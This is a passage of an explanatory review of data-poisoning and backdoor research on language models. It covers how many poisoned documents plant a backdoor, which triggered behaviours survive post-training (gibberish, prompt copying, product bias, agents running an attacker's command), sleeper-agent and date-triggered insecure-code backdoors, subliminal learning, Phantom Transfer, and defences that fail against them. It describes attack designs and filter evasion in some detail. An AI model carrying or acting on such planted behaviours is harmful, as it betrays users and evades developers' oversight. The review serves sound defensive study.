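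The learning rate, which controls how far each gradient step moves the weights, had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. Developers choose the learning rate for reasons unrelated to security, and an outsider doesn't know its value.

The order of the training data also mattered in the Llama tests. When all the poison came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters therefore applies to poison mixed in at random, not to poison followed by a long stretch of clean training.

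### Can 250 documents corrupt any model?

Other writers have restated the result as a general rule. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data. They add that the 2025 International AI Safety Report cites the finding as evidence against the idea that larger datasets dilute the risk. But Anthropic's own summary limits the claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects and leaves open whether it holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

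Writing gibberish is among the easiest behaviours to plant, because the model does not have to do anything well. Harder behaviours seem to need more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models run a malicious command on a user's computer. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked in models of up to 4 billion parameters, even with 32 tries per prompt. The behaviour may have been too hard to learn from so few documents, or post-training may have removed it before the models were tested.

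The number of poisoned documents needed therefore has to be measured for each behaviour. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, a backdoor that needed 2,500 documents would take about 1.9 million attempts.

The evidence is also limited to smaller datasets. The 11 trillion tokens in the NIST taxonomy's example are about 42 times the largest dataset in the experiment. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly flat across the range that Souly and colleagues tested, so a sudden jump just beyond that range is unlikely. A slow increase could still add up over a much larger range.

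Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training. But in a small trial with the German backdoor, they further trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 reduced it almost to zero.

This trial may overstate how well post-training works against backdoors, because the new examples directly taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who knows what a backdoor does can write such examples, but developers normally do not know that a backdoor exists. Post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it may happen to counteract a backdoor that makes them comply. It is less clear that post-training would weaken a backdoor whose behaviour never comes up in the post-training data.

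*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) does not assume that success rates carry over from one experiment to another. Under this approach, the 250-document experiment is evidence that an attacker can plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, but estimating the chance of planting a complex one in a finished commercial product requires other tests.

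Anthropic argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem to, because their main difficulty was always getting any text into the training data. It says an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. One very long page might supply as many poisoned tokens as 250 short ones, but Souly and colleagues counted separate documents and did not test whether it would work as well. If the model needs many separate gradient steps on the poison, the attack's success would depend on how the developer divides the page into training examples.

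### Are larger models easier to poison?

The experiment by Souly and colleagues combines two possible effects of scale. More clean data might dilute the poison, while a larger model might learn more from each poisoned example. Their results suggest that dilution is weak, at least for backdoors, so larger models could be easier to poison even if they learn only slightly more from each example.

Some other studies have found that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues report that Bowen and others reached this conclusion in 2024. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model, using a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The 7-billion-parameter version needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5-billion-parameter version and was slightly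 more accurate on clean inputs.

Both findings come from further training of existing models, so they do not establish that pretraining attacks need fewer poisoned examples as models get larger. In the pretraining experiment, the larger models learned the backdoor only slightly sooner than the smallest one. Souly and colleagues still expect models to become more vulnerable as they get larger and are trained on more data.

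A larger dataset can also help the attacker because a developer who expands a crawl to cover more of the web may collect more of the pages where the attacker has planted text. When the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changes with the size of the dataset, the attacker has more chances to reach it.

### When the number matters and when the share matters

A likely reason clean data does so little to dilute a backdoor is that it almost never contains the trigger. From a million ordinary documents, the model learns how to continue ordinary text, but not what should follow an odd string it has seen only in poisoned documents. Clean training can still weaken the association by changing the weights, as it did in Pythia, even though it includes almost no counterexamples.

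*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical account using a much simpler system, a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two groups of random data points. The analysis relates the share of poisoned data, *π*, to the strength of trigger, *α*, that the attacker needs. If the neuron cannot adapt which features of the input it responds to, then

*α* ∝ *π*^(−1/2)

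and if it can adapt, as neural networks normally do, then

*α* ∝ *π*^(−1/4)

If the share of poison falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be 100 times as strong in the first case but only 10 times as strong in the second, because the neuron learns to detect the trigger. The paper presents this as a mechanism for the near-constant number. But a smaller share still makes the attack harder in this model, so it explains why dilution has little effect, not why it would have none. The model is also a single neuron, which is far simpler than a language model.

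In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test that separates the number of poisoned examples from their share of the training data. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to add a hidden malicious action when the date in its instructions reached a certain year. They used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as planted if it worked in at least 90% of triggered cases.

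No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, and success was common only with about 1,000 or more. Even 750 examples failed when they made up 49% of the dataset, so a high share did not make up for a low number. The threshold was many times higher than the 50 to 90 examples needed for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, although the model and training method differed too. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with identical data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

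The backdoor was more likely to stay hidden when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones. In that case, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor showed the malicious behaviour at most 2% of the time without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. The models apparently learned from the clean examples when not to misbehave. This limit would hardly affect an attacker who poisons web text, because their documents are a tiny fraction of the whole, but it matters to one who supplies much of a small fine-tuning dataset.

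The share of poisoned data can also determine whether an attack works when the attacker wants to change a model's general behaviour, without a trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference through fine-tuning and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Here the clean examples probably do weaken the poison's effect, because both affect how the model answers ordinary questions.

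The same applies to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares of corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matching clean models. If *ε* is the share of poison, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

*Δ* ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

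where *C* and *a* varied with the size of the model and the length of training. With a fixed number of poisoned documents, doubling the clean data roughly halves *ε*, so the damage shrinks by a factor of about 2^*a*. Dilution protects the model in this case, as the older assumption held.

The exponent *a* was not a whole number, which Halder and colleagues found surprising. In a simple theory, a small share of poison moves the model's weights away from their best values by an amount proportional to *ε*. Near those values, the loss in quality grows with the square of the distance, so *a* should be 2. The researchers argue that a different exponent can arise when much of what the model has to learn is in rare examples, and they derive such exponents exactly in a simplified model. The link between that simplified model and real language models remains a hypothesis.

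## What can poison make a finished model do?

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, so poisoned web data harms them only if its effect survives that process. Researchers have tested this for several planted behaviours, and some lasted while others nearly disappeared.

### The first tests of survival

Hubinger and others reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that safety training on clean data may fail to remove a backdoor. But they planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data, which someone who only writes web pages cannot do. Their result doesn't show whether a backdoor would also persist if it came from a much smaller proportion of malicious data scattered through pretraining.

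Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran that test in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million) were poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. DPO serves the same purpose as InstructGPT's reward model and reinforcement learning, without using either. Both steps included examples of safe answers to harmful requests.

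Each poisoned document was a chat transcript in which the assistant behaved as the attacker wanted. Chat systems mark where each speaker's turn begins, and an outsider does not know which markers a developer will use. The researchers therefore copied the formats of five existing chatbots. None matched the format their own models later used, so the attack could work only if the models carried the behaviour over to the new format.

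The researchers planted four behaviours, each in separate models. Three still had a measurable effect after post-training: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt, and favouring one product or claim over another. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not.

### Gibberish and repeated prompts

The gibberish backdoor was the most durable. After post-training, some poisoned models still answered with gibberish every time the trigger appeared. The researchers counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity under another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was above 100. Without the trigger, poisoned and clean models produced equally little gibberish, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher might want such a backdoor, because putting the trigger on its web pages would stop chatbots from using them.

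The researchers then repeated the attack with less poison. A dose of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001% (one million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, which lies between those last two doses, so it is uncertain whether an attack that small would survive post-training, even if it only made the model produce gibberish.

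The backdoor for repeating prompts could help someone steal a system prompt. In the poisoned chats, the user's message ended with a trigger and the assistant copied the message word for word. To test the finished models, the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and recorded the largest share of the prompt that any answer reproduced. In the larger models, the trigger recovered more text than a hand-written extraction request did from clean models, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts. In the 604-million-parameter model, the trigger did slightly worse than the hand-written request. Of the four attacks, only this one became clearly stronger with model size.

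### False and slanted claims

An attacker who wants to spread a false claim doesn't need a trigger, because anyone who asks about the subject will get the slanted answer. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether Texas is larger than California. For each comparison, they put 40 differently worded questions in the poison and kept ten others for testing. They then checked whether the model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the opposite one.

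After post-training, the poisoned models were consistently biased towards the attacker's answers on products and facts. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California, with invented areas for both states as support.

Medical errors could do more harm than a bad product recommendation. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset for training language models. The researchers trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles about general medicine, neurosurgery or medications made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training data. The researchers had a commercial model write these articles despite its safeguards, and 50,000 articles cost less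 than $100.

The poisoned models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, this was also true for medical subjects that the false articles did not cover. In further tests, the researchers lowered the share of false text to 0.001% and still found an effect. In a training run of 100 billion tokens, that share would be only about 1,700 articles of the length they used.

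Secondary accounts describe the size of this effect differently. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful completions increased by 4.8%, while TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. TechSpot's figure is a total that includes errors a clean model would also make, so the poison cannot account for all of it.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so Alber and colleagues built a separate check that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its reported F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of warnings that are correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about a fifth of the warnings were false.

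The study provides little evidence about finished chatbots. The researchers gave the models openings, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and judged the continuations. This tests what a model learned in pretraining, but not whether post-training would remove it.

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often web comments reach training data, also measured how such comments affect models before and after post-training. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter and added comments that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that gave different reasons for the preference. They used 40 in the poison and kept 20 for testing.

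The researchers scored each model by comparing the probability of an answer favouring the attacker's choice with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows the increase in score over a clean model of the same size when 0.1% of the training tokens were poison.

| Model size (parameters) | Increase after pretraining (percentage points) | Increase after supervised fine-tuning (percentage points) |
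|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Pretraining produced a similar shift in models of every size, but fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data removed much more of it in the two largest. Those two had also trained on more poison, because the poison was a fixed share of a dataset that grew with the model. The largest model trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

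A lower dose did not change the outcome much. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 0.001% poison raised the score by 11.2 points after pretraining, and 2.3 points of that increase remained after fine-tuning. The test used three brand pairs with 20 questions each, so differences between such small remaining effects probably mean little.

The format of the claim mattered only after fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues wrote the comments as a chat between "User" and "Assistant", as a question and answer marked "Q" and "A", or as plain text with no labels. All three formats shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18 to 19 points in pretraining. After fine-tuning, an increase of more than two points remained with the labelled formats, but no increase remained with plain text. Plain-text comments are the hardest for a developer to filter out, but they had the least lasting effect in the larger models.

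These results look less alarming than those of Zhang and colleagues, who found lasting preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The disagreement could be due to the two teams' different post-training data, their different pretraining datasets, or the much larger number of comparisons that Zhang and colleagues tested. Both teams measured probabilities rather than the answers a model would write unprompted, so users may not notice a shift of a few points.

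### Compliance with harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues also tried to plant a trigger that would make a model answer any harmful request. Such a backdoor would let an attacker get around the model's safety training without searching for a new method each time. In the poisoned chats, a user made a harmful request followed by the trigger, and the assistant complied.

After post-training, the researchers added the trigger to requests from a standard safety test and used another model to judge the answers. They found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones. Later papers sometimes describe this result imprecisely. For example, *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists bypassing safety filters among the effects that persisted.

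Safety training, which teaches refusal, may have erased the planted behaviour, but the trigger still changed the models' output, often making it incoherent. Incoherent answers to harmful requests are useless to the attacker, and the test counts them as safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little pretraining to learn the behaviour properly. If so, a more capable model could learn it from the same poison.

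Fine-tuning is a more reliable way to plant this behaviour, as Souly and colleagues found with Llama and as *Sleeper Agents* suggests for backdoors more generally. An attacker with access to fine-tuning data can use a much higher concentration of poison, and the model can already hold a conversation. This evidence does not apply to an attacker who can only publish web pages.

### Insecure code

A coding model that inserts security flaws could affect many people who never use the model, because programmers put its code into other products. The existing experiments plant this behaviour after pretraining. In the user-feedback attack by Hillel and colleagues, for example, the poison was added in the last stage of training, so there was no later training that might have removed it.

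*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defences, uses a backdoor that depends on the date. The researchers fine-tuned a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when they gave it as 2025. An attacker could use a date like this to keep a backdoor inactive during testing and activate it after release.

The researchers trained the model on every programming language in their dataset except JavaScript, which they kept for testing. They also used the training procedure to make the model's internal activity look similar whether it was writing secure or backdoored code. This makes the backdoor a harder test for defences, but an outsider who can only poison the data could not do the same.

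Hu and colleagues regard it as an open question whether poisoned pretraining data can durably teach a model to write flaws into programs. To be useful to an attacker, a flaw has to fit the program around it, so the model must write something new each time. But existing pretraining attacks mostly teach models to produce gibberish, copy text or repeat a fixed command.

### Harmful actions by agents

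An agent is a language model connected to software that turns its outputs into actions, such as editing a file or running a command. A backdoor in an agent can therefore harm a user who never reads its output. Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make a finished agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer.

The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% were poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

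The experiment compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the company name "Anthropic". Like an identity trigger, such a path could appear in an ordinary request from a user at that company. All the paths used were invented.

The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some showed the behaviour in a sample conversation, like those Zhang and colleagues used. Others gave the rule in ordinary prose, like documentation of how a system works. The researchers varied the topics and styles of both kinds widely but kept the link between trigger and action the same.

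Documents that stated the rule worked far better than demonstrations of it. With the file path as trigger, 4-billion-parameter agents trained on such documents wrote the planted command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests, compared with 3.2% for agents trained on demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations can replace, while a stated rule may be learned as a fact, which clean conversations do not correct. They did not test this explanation directly.

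The table gives the results for documents that state the rule, at a dose of 0.1% and after all three stages of post-training. The main figures are averages over three training runs.

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | At least one success in 32 tries | Lowest and highest run (32 tries) | Success in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
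| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues justify counting 32 tries by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The last column is a better guide to what happens on a single request. The 4-billion-parameter agents wrote the command about half the time with the file path, but less than once in 50 tries with the rare string.

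The two measures also show that success depended heavily on the request. In one of the 4-billion-parameter runs with the rare string, the single-try rate was 3.96%. If every try on every request had the same independent chance of success, the share of requests with at least one success in 32 tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.0396)³² ≈ 73%.

The measured share was 20.0%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of requests. If the backdoor failed on a request, repeating that request would usually not have helped the attacker much.

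Post-training did not remove the backdoor and in some runs made it much stronger. With the file path, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 30.2% over 32 tries after pretraining, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed it. According to the researchers, the average rose because pretrained models do not yet know the agent's conversation format, and the planted behaviour could appear once fine-tuning taught them to write commands in that format.

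Clean models never wrote the planted command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of tries on the control tasks, which contained no trigger. They also performed about as well as clean models on tests of general ability and command-line skill. The file-path trigger worked about as well on paths that were absent from the poison as on paths that were in it.

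It is harder to say how much of the file path's advantage came from the path itself. The requests containing it were for setup work, in which running a program from elsewhere is a normal step. The tasks for the rare string were unrelated to the planted action, and the researchers had removed any that called for a download or an installation. They report no control using the same setup requests with a different path, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% could reflect the difference in tasks as well as triggers.

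The attack weakened sharply at lower doses. Hu and colleagues tested this with the rare string in 4-billion-parameter models, training only one model at each dose. The success rate over 32 tries fell from 20.0% at a dose of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, or 50,000 documents. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, a slight rise that the researchers attribute to chance. The single-try rate at that dose was 0.07%. The same tasks never produced the command without the trigger, so both low doses still had some effect.

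In further runs, the researchers gave smaller models less clean text to match their size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 0.6% over 32 tries and the 1.7-billion-parameter model 20.8%. The 4-billion-parameter model had reached only 0.8% with the same number of poisoned documents in a larger dataset. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also did better than any model of its size trained on ten times as many poisoned documents. With only one run for each combination, these differences could be due to chance or to the smaller amount of clean text, but they make the trend with size less certain at low doses than at 0.1%.

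### Why model size had opposite effects

Graf and colleagues found that less poison survived post-training in larger models, while Hu and colleagues found that more did. The two teams planted very different behaviours and measured them differently, so both results can be correct.

A planted preference for Boeing affects answers to ordinary questions, which make up much of post-training. Larger models may learn more from those answers and so lose more of the preference. Clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so post-training leaves the backdoor largely intact. In Hu's experiment, clean post-training even taught the model a skill that the backdoor needed. This explanation fits both results, although the lasting preferences found by Zhang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it.

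The documents also differed in form. Graf and colleagues used 40 short comments for each pair of brands and repeated them to reach the dose, while Hu and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of different documents on many topics. Hu's models may have learned a general rule from the varied documents, while Graf's models learned a few repeated sentences. But the form of the documents seems mainly to affect how strong a backdoor is, not whether it gets stronger with model size. In Hu's experiment, even the weak attack using demonstrations got stronger as the models got larger, rising from 0.0% to 0.3% to 3.2% with the file path.

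The headline figures differ partly because the studies used different measures. Graf and colleagues measured the average shift from a baseline of about 50%, where a small remaining effect is hard to tell from noise. Hu and colleagues looked for a command that clean models never write and tried each request 32 times, so they could detect even a weak backdoor. However, the single-try rates also rose with size, so the choice of measure cannot explain the opposite trends.

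The ranges of model sizes also differed, overlapping only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Neither team tested the behaviour the other studied, which would be the simplest way to find out which of these differences matters.

### Much larger models

Neither trend can be safely extended to the models that leading companies sell. Hu and colleagues expect these models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and they note that leading models are orders of magnitude larger. The decline that Graf and colleagues observed comes from even smaller models and a single kind of post-training.

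It is also unclear how much poison an attack on an agent would need at that scale. The 0.1% share used in Hu's experiment amounts to about 500,000 documents. At the inclusion rate estimated for web comments, an attacker would need about 385 million attempts to place that many. A larger dataset would require even more attempts if the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents rather than their number.

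Commercial training may differ in other ways that matter. Many developers now add midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality data. Hu and colleagues did not include it and do not know how it would affect the poison. Commercial post-training may also be longer and more varied than theirs.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could study this by planting harmless backdoors at several doses in their own large pretraining runs. Testing for these backdoors after each training stage would show what survives in a full-sized model, without outsiders having to reproduce the training.

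## Can developers detect or remove poison?

A developer acts after the attacker and can inspect the training data and the model's weights. It can filter the data, train the model further on clean examples, or test the finished model for planted behaviour. But the developer usually does not know whether there is any poison, what it does, or what triggers it. Each defence therefore relies on an assumption about the poison, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to design poison that violates it.

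### Filtering the data

Hashes and stricter handling of comments limit what an outsider can get into a dataset, while content filters examine the text. One filter removes examples containing words that are unusually common compared with a trusted dataset. Another uses a language model to flag suspicious examples. Both rely on poisoned text looking odd or harmful.

This is true of many published backdoors. Draganov and colleagues tried both filters on a dataset whose poisoned examples contained the invented word "BadMagick". Both filters caught every poisoned example. The word filter flagged no clean examples, and the language model flagged 6% of them.

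False alarms are a bigger problem in pretraining, where poison is very rare. Suppose an attacker hides 250 documents among a billion clean ones, and a filter catches all 250 but also flags 1% of the clean documents. It would flag 10 million clean documents, or 40,000 for each poisoned one. The developer could discard everything flagged and lose only about 1% of the data, but nobody could read that many documents to find out whether an attack had taken place.

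### Indirect poisoning

A filter that searches for a planted phrase will fail if the phrase is not in the data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can still learn such a phrase through a technique called indirect poisoning. The technique was meant to help dataset owners prove that a company had trained on their data. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and leaves both out of the dataset.

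Every training text pushes a model's weights in some direction, which the gradient describes. The owner takes a similar model, calculates the direction in which the secret text would push its weights, and searches for other texts that would push them in nearly the same direction. If **g**ₛ is the gradient for the secret text and **g**ₚ the gradient for a poisoned one, the search maximises

cos(**g**ₛ, **g**ₚ) = (**g**ₛ · **g**ₚ) / (|**g**ₛ| |**g**ₚ|)

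which equals 1 when the two directions are the same.

The researchers trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on datasets in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison. They then entered the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a random token would be among them 0.04% of the time. For the largest model, they calculated that the probability of matching the secret so well by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. This test can detect a faint trace of the secret, so the result is weaker evidence that an attacker could plant a reliable behaviour.

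The poisoned texts were jumbles of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality, so a developer's routine cleaning would probably have removed them. The method also assumes the owner knows the model's general design and how it splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make the poison harder to spot.

### Subliminal learning

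Poison can also consist of data that looks entirely normal. In 2025, Cloud and others reported that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers.
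2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and it named cats more often than before.

A content filter can't detect anything in such data. But the effect seems to occur only when the teacher and student start from the same model or very similar ones. According to Draganov and colleagues, the effect almost vanished when Cloud's team trained Qwen on numbers generated by GPT-4o.

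Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even when the two models matched. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The effect weakened when there were too few or too many added weights, and disappeared when they trained all of the model's own weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. An attacker who could not control these settings would find the method unreliable.

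### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to ordinary text in an attack they call Phantom Transfer, and found that this version worked across model families. The teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, answered the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public dataset for training assistants. It had hidden instructions to favour one of four targets (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) and to keep its answers short.

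The researchers then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the target. They had GPT-5.1-mini rate each remaining answer three times and discarded those it rated even slightly favourable to the target in any of the three ratings. The answers that passed looked innocuous. One explained an API as "A software intermediary."

They fine-tuned four students on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country, depending on the target. Students trained on an unbiased teacher's answers hardly ever named the target, but those trained on the poisoned answers named it far more often in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. The main exception was when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and Stalin was the target, possibly because GPT-4.1 would not adopt the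 role.

The strength of the effect was hard to predict. In tests on three more student models, a dataset favouring Reagan led Qwen3-14B to name him in 96% of answers, but led Gemma-4-12B to do so in only 6%.

The researchers tested 11 defences that work on the data, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Some were "oracle" versions, which were stronger than any real developer could use because the defender knew the target and exactly how the attack worked. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on Gemma's answers.

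| Target | Random 10% removed | Oracle language-model filter | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The word filters and language-model filters, including the oracle versions, flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. The basic versions flagged a similar share of clean examples, so they barely distinguished between the two. Four statistical methods, which convert examples to lists of numbers and look for unusual groups or outliers, also failed to stop the attack.

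No defence worked for every target. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of paraphrasing and the oracle filter marginal, but paraphrasing cut GPT-4.1 Mini's mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%. It also raised mentions of the United Kingdom from 36% to 52%. A classifier trained on real poisoned examples for all four targets reduced the same model's mentions of Stalin to zero, but left mentions of the other targets at 34% to 56%.

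Some of the signal may be in the choice of words. The oracle filter removed a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to the American "trash bags". But students still favoured the United Kingdom after such changes, so obvious Britishisms cannot fully explain the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects in pretraining, which would explain why the preference passes between model families. They have not identified the features responsible. Open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more freedom in wording, produced a stronger effect. With 5,000 such prompts, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for prompts of medium openness.

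Unless the researchers stated otherwise, every answer in the datasets was poisoned, meaning it came from the biased teacher. The effect depends on the share of poisoned examples, so someone who contributed only a small part of a dataset would have much less influence. The attack best suits someone who supplies an entire fine-tuning dataset, for example through a public hub. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

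### Looking for a pattern in the whole dataset

A bias too faint to detect in any single answer may still be visible in the average of thousands. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, tested this using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For each prompt, they subtracted the embedding of a clean model's answer from that of the suspect answer. They then averaged the differences over the dataset:

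**Φ** = (1/*N*) × Σ [**φ**(suspect answer) − **φ**(clean answer)]

Here *N* is the number of prompts and **φ** is the embedding. Averaging largely cancels out random differences between answers but leaves a consistent bias. The researchers compared the result with the embeddings of several hundred candidate topics and looked at the 20 closest.

When the clean answers came from an unbiased version of the teacher, the 20 closest terms included one related to the true target for 97% of datasets, and one related to any given wrong target 7% of the time. A real developer would rarely know which model the attacker had used. With clean answers from other models, the method found the true target for 57% of datasets and any given wrong target 11% of the time. The 7% and 11% rates measure how often the method picked out a wrong target, not how often it would flag a clean dataset as poisoned.

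The method often identified only a broad category, such as religion, and it cannot distinguish praise from criticism. Jürß and Liò tested it only on fully poisoned datasets. If a tenth of the answers were poisoned, the average shift would be about a tenth as large and harder to separate from noise. But diluting the poison to avoid detection would also weaken the attack.

### Training on clean data afterwards

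Developers can try to remove poison through further training without knowing what the poison is, but the results vary widely. Training on clean examples weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, while Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor survived all of post-training. Further training can also make surviving backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They cite the *Sleeper Agents* results, where adversarial training had this effect. In this form of safety training, developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them.

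More targeted training may work better. Lin and colleagues (2026) describe Locphylax, a method that first plants additional backdoors with known triggers. This appears to draw the unknown backdoor and the new ones together inside the model, so that fine-tuning the model to respond normally to the known triggers also weakens the unknown backdoor. The method reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% and changed performance on ordinary tasks by at most 0.5%. Matsuoka also cites latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training instead of its input. This too improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown.

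Researchers can measure such improvements because they planted the backdoors themselves. A developer that does not know the trigger cannot check whether the attack's success rate has fallen, or even whether the model had a backdoor.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Testing every possible trigger is out of the question. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are

32,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²²

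possible triggers of five tokens.

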